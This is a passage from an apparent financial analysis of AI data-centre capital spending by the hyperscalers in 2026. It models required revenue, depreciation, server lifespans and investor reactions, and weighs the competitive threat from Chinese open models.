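Alphabet plans to put about 60% of its 2026 capex into servers and 40% into data centres and network equipment, according to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026). If all four companies spent their $870 billion that way, $522 billion would go to servers and $348 billion to the rest.

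In Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, servers and network equipment have a useful life of six years and buildings one of seven to 40. The calculation here uses six years for servers and 15 for everything else. Fifteen years is roughly right if a quarter of the $348 billion buys network equipment and the rest pays for buildings that last 25 years. In billions of dollars, yearly depreciation is:

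$$\frac{522}{6} + \frac{348}{15} \approx 87 + 23 = 110$$

A 10% return on $870 billion is $87 billion after tax. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, the companies need an operating profit of:

$$\frac{87}{1 - 0.21} \approx 110$$

Google Cloud's operating profit is 35.6% of its revenue. At a 35% margin, a profit of $110 billion would require about $315 billion in revenue. Profit and depreciation account for $220 billion of that, which leaves $95 billion for electricity, staff, research and other running costs.

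| $ billion a year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on servers | 87 | 174 |
| Depreciation on buildings and networks | 23 | 23 |
| Running costs | 95 | 95 |
| Operating profit | 110 | 110 |
| Revenue needed | 315 | 402 |

Halving the servers' life raises the revenue needed by 28%. If revenue stayed at $315 billion, operating profit would fall to $23 billion and ROIC would fall from 10% to about 2%.

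For comparison, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had combined revenue of about $278 billion in 2025, by Shipp and Beale's estimates. The $315 billion would have to come on top of existing sales, and it would pay for only one year of capex. Some of the new revenue could come from advertising, where Meta and Alphabet use AI to choose which ads people see.

The calculation requires a 10% return on the full purchase price every year, which is strict because the money tied up in a server shrinks as the server ages. But it also makes the generous assumption that customers use all the new capacity from the first day.

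### How long does a server last?

The companies differ on how long their equipment will remain useful. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion and added $1 to earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The same month, Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It had also decided to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Amazon's explanation, quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, was that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

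In April, Fortune (2026) reported a harsher argument, that AI hardware is worth having for only about three years. On this view, equipment is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. That definition probably underestimates how long a server is useful, because a company that has already paid for one gains by running it as long as the revenue exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Old servers can therefore keep earning for years while computing is scarce, though less than they did when new.

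Amazon told investors in July that servers and network equipment pay for themselves in about three years and then generate cash for another two or three. Its data-centre buildings should last more than 30 years, long enough for five or six generations of servers, according to 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, a Chinese report on Goldman Sachs research. If the servers became worthless after three years, Amazon would recover its money but earn almost no return.

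Fortune (2026) noted that Microsoft had announced it would extend the useful life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years, which would reduce its reported capex. The reduction probably comes from how leases are classified. A 15-year lease on a building with a 15-year life counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. If the building has a 25-year life, the same lease can count as ordinary rent. Microsoft pays the landlord the same amount either way, so the change doesn't show whether the investment is a good one.

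### Goldman's estimate

Goldman Sachs made a similar calculation in September for six companies, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. It expects them to spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 15% return, they would need revenue of about $1.42 trillion from this equipment in 2028–2030, or some $474 billion a year. Since $870 billion is about half of Goldman's total, halving the bank's other figures makes the two calculations comparable:

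| $ billion a year | 10% return on $870 billion | Half of Goldman's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 110 | 138 |
| Running costs | 95 | 17 |
| Operating profit | 110 | 82 |
| Revenue needed | 315 | 237 |

Goldman's depreciation figure is higher because it assumes servers last five years. Its figure for running costs is far lower, at $836 million a year per gigawatt. That would pay for a data centre's power and maintenance but leave little for AI research, software development or sales staff. Most of the gap between the two revenue figures comes from the difference in running costs.

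Goldman's 15% target is also less demanding than it sounds. The bank calculates the return on average yearly capex of $863 billion, but depreciation on the full $1.73 trillion. A 15% return on the full amount would require about $638 billion of revenue a year, or $1.9 trillion over three years. That matches the top of Goldman's range, which the bank labels a 30% return. Using half the cost is partly justified, because a server's average book value over its life is about half its price. But 2028–2030 are the early years for this equipment, when its book value will usually still be more than half its price.

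Server life matters even more in Goldman's model than in the calculation for $870 billion. About $1.21 trillion of the spending is for servers, chips and networks. If these lasted three years instead of five, depreciation would rise by $161 billion a year and the revenue needed would rise by a third, to about $635 billion.

In a separate Goldman note from the same week, strategist Ryan Hammond estimated that the largest AI infrastructure companies needed about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). This agrees with the larger model, in which a return of zero takes $908 billion over three years, or $303 billion a year. Hammond's estimate looks more optimistic only because it doesn't include any return on the investment.

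Goldman finds its target achievable because customers have already signed so many contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would need about $1 trillion of the revenue, equal to 59% of their combined cloud backlog of $1.69 trillion in June. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet. This comparison is too favourable because customers will pay part of the backlog before 2028 and part after 2030, and those payments must also cover data centres from before 2026. About half of the contracts in Wood's wider backlog depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldman also excludes leased data centres, as Wallstreetcn's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* points out, so the companies need additional revenue to pay the rent.

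Morgan Stanley expects much higher returns than Goldman requires. It assumes that a company renting out AI chips takes in $22.9 billion a year per gigawatt, for a return of about 31%. Companies need only $11.6 billion to reach Goldman's target, so they could still reach it if rental prices fell by nearly half. Higher equipment costs would reduce this margin. Goldman allows $42 billion per gigawatt in total, including about $13 billion for land and buildings, but Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from its next chip system alone. At those prices, companies would need closer to $14.5 billion a year.

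The revenue needed to justify the spending also rises every year. *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026) compares data-centre spending with the revenue of the whole AI industry, a broader measure than Goldman's. The estimate rose from $200 billion in September 2023 to $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Goldman expects its six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion in 2028–2030, which will also have to earn a return.

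### What the cloud businesses earn now

Google Cloud's revenue rose 81.8% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.8 billion, and its operating margin rose from about 21% to 35.6%. Operating profit roughly tripled, from $2.8 billion to $8.8 billion. Kataria reports that analysts had expected less revenue and a much lower margin. In the third quarter, revenue doubled from a year earlier.

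Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 43% in the second quarter and passed $100 billion in annual revenue, according to the newsletter Arpu. Microsoft forecast growth of about 45% for the third quarter. Amazon's AWS had revenue of about $37.7 billion in the first quarter, 17% more than its quarterly average for 2025, and an operating margin of 37.7%. Goldman puts the three clouds' combined growth at more than 45% in the second quarter.

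These companies did not have the empty data centres and falling margins that would normally accompany overbuilding. Alphabet said demand exceeded its capacity and it would rent computing from outside suppliers, although this costs more and would reduce its third-quarter margin. Its advertising business was also growing, with Google Search revenue up 17%.

The research firm Morningstar concluded that returns were "showing up for Alphabet across its primary segments". Its *Alphabet Earnings* advised investors to pay more attention to AI demand than to negative free cash flow, but kept the firm's estimate of the shares' value at $433 even though Google Cloud had done far better than analysts expected.

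Google Cloud's margin makes the business look somewhat more profitable than it is. Alphabet records much of its AI research as a cost of the whole company, and Shipp and Beale assign 30% of those shared costs to Google Cloud to get a fairer figure. More importantly, data centres still under construction don't reduce profit yet. Analysts forecast that depreciation at the three clouds will rise from 16.8% of revenue in 2025 to 31.6% in 2030. To keep their margins, the companies would have to cut other costs by nearly 15% of revenue.

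Shipp and Beale use these forecasts to model an average of the three cloud businesses, which had an ROIC of 16.7% in 2025:

| Scenario | Yearly revenue growth, 2025–2030 | Operating margin in 2030 | ROIC in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts, with extra savings from scale | 34% | 41.3% | 22.9% |
| Analysts' forecasts | 34% | About 36% | 17.1% |
| Demand disappoints and companies cut capex | 22% | 24.4% | 8.7% |
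| Demand weakens and capex stays high | 17.8% | 17.5% | 4.7% |

In the worst case, revenue still more than doubles in five years, but the return falls below the cost of capital. Fast growth at the cloud companies is therefore weak evidence that the spending will earn an adequate return, unless growth stays close to the 34% analysts expect. Shipp and Beale consider the 8.7% outcome realistic. In that outcome, the companies could repay their debts but disappoint their shareholders, which is what Wood means by capital destruction.

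Averages can also hide the return on the newest spending. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that past investment booms ended when the next investment no longer earned more than it cost to finance. A company with many profitable older data centres can still report a good ROIC for some time after that point.

### Wood's case for Chinese models

Wood thinks cheap Chinese models will take the market and push down prices. Many of these models are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. In June he cited GLM-5.2, from Z.ai. He had heard that it was almost as good as Anthropic's models for business customers, at a quarter of the price per token. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. In July he added Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI.

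His main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can use models from many companies. The figures are in trillions of tokens:

| Week | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Chinese share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | 4.37 | – | – |
| To 21 June 2026 | 21.37 | 5.76 | 79% |
| To 19 July 2026 | 36.39 | 7.39 | 83% |

Figures in Open Magazine show that use of the Chinese models grew eightfold in under three months. Use of the leading American models also grew, by 28% in the four weeks to 19 July, so the Chinese models were gaining share in a growing market.

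OpenRouter covers only a small and unusual part of that market. Its users can switch models easily and often choose by price. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic or through AWS doesn't appear in the counts, and neither does someone using ChatGPT on a phone. The counts also miss some use of Chinese models, such as by a company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Wood's June count covers only the nine most popular models, according to *Jefferies*, ANI's report on that note. When a Chinese model displaces an American one from the top nine, all use of the American model disappears from the count.

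Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 36.39 trillion tokens a week would bring in about $36 million, or $1.9 billion a year. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. The counts are good evidence that many developers find Chinese models adequate for some tasks, but weak evidence that American companies have lost most of their paying customers.

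Wood also predicted in June that Anthropic's growth would slow before its share listing as customers tried to use fewer tokens. Growth did slow, but revenue still rose 47% in the third quarter, which does not suggest that many customers were leaving for cheaper models.

### Do lower prices mean lower returns?

If the price of a token falls by 75%, customers have to use four times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Greater efficiency can increase total use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. On OpenRouter, the leading models' combined token count rose 61% in the four weeks to 19 July. Lower prices, better models and new uses may all have contributed, but the counts can't separate these causes.

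The important number for a data centre's owner is revenue per server, and how cheaper tokens affect it depends on why they became cheaper. Suppose one of Norland's servers produces 10 million tokens an hour at $1 per million and earns $10 an hour. If a more efficient model lets the server produce 40 million tokens an hour, Norland can cut the price to 25 cents per million and still earn $10. If a competitor forces the same price cut while output stays at 10 million, the server earns $2.50.

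By September there were signs of both a computing shortage and falling prices. Wallstreetcn mentions downward pressure on the price of renting AI chips, but in the same quarter Anthropic paid much more for computing on short-term deals than under its long-term contracts.

A switch to Chinese models would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more directly than the hyperscalers, which can rent out servers to run almost any model. Azure already offers some 11,000 models, and the number of Microsoft customers using more than one AI provider has increased fivefold. The hyperscalers would lose more if customers moved their AI work to their own computers. Jefferies quoted an unnamed contact who saw a "massive acceleration" in such moves, but the moves must have been small compared with new demand, because the large clouds were growing faster at the time. The hyperscalers would also suffer if OpenAI or Anthropic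 lost so much business that it couldn't pay for its contracts.

Wood himself relies on the Jevons paradox when he recommends memory chip makers. He expects falling token prices to increase use so much that memory prices rise. This is consistent with his pessimism about the hyperscalers if competition keeps tokens cheap while chip makers charge more. The hyperscalers would then have full data centres but poor profits, like the airlines he compares them with.

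### How shareholders reacted

Wood wrote in July that investors' doubts about returns could intensify during the results season. Alphabet's shares had already fallen after its results on 22 July, even though revenue and earnings per share beat expectations. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* found no single reason for the fall but suggested three possible ones: the higher capex forecast, a lower operating margin than in the first quarter, and the first negative quarter of free cash flow.

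Microsoft's shares rose 15% a few days later. Azure had grown only about half as fast as Google Cloud, but Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, and its capex forecast had fallen to $175 billion because of an accounting change. The difference suggests that shareholders worried more about how soon the spending would produce cash than about demand for AI. Microsoft's heavier use of leases helped its free cash flow, which mostly excludes finance leases.

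Wood was right that investors would look harder at returns, but they had begun to distinguish between the companies well before his note. After the autumn 2025 results, Goldman Sachs observed that investors were moving out of AI infrastructure companies with weak profit growth and debt-funded capex. Fortune (2026) reported that Ben Snider, a strategist at the bank, predicted in January 2026 that the profits needed to justify the spending would not appear and that investors would pick winners and losers among the technology companies. He also expected capex growth to slow, which it did not.

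Their doubts had little effect on the companies' plans. On 7 October, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them* that the companies were "spending themselves into oblivion", but forecasts of their capex kept rising after that.

Investors became more nervous during October. CoreWeave and Oracle fell on 8 October, after the report on OpenAI's revenue. A week later South Korea's main share index lost 7.57% in a day, with heavy losses at Samsung and SK Hynix. Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*, attributes the fall to doubts about whether AI investment could last and to persistent US inflation.

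The October results gave shareholders more to worry about. Alphabet's net income fell 24.3%, to $26.5 billion, though losses on its investments explain part of that. Meta's free cash flow fell 55.8%, to $13.8 billion, apparently for the first nine months of the year, even though its earnings had grown strongly. Meta has no large cloud business, so investors have to look for the return on its data centres in its advertising sales.

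AI shares then fell sharply in November. Four hyperscalers had just sold more than $65 billion of bonds in eight days, spreads and CDS prices were rising, and concerns about inflation and OpenAI's revenue remained. Any of these worries could lower share prices without changing what investors expected the data centres to earn. Higher interest rates, for example, make all future profits worth less today. Oracle's fall on 4 December is more directly connected to returns, because it followed the news that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal.
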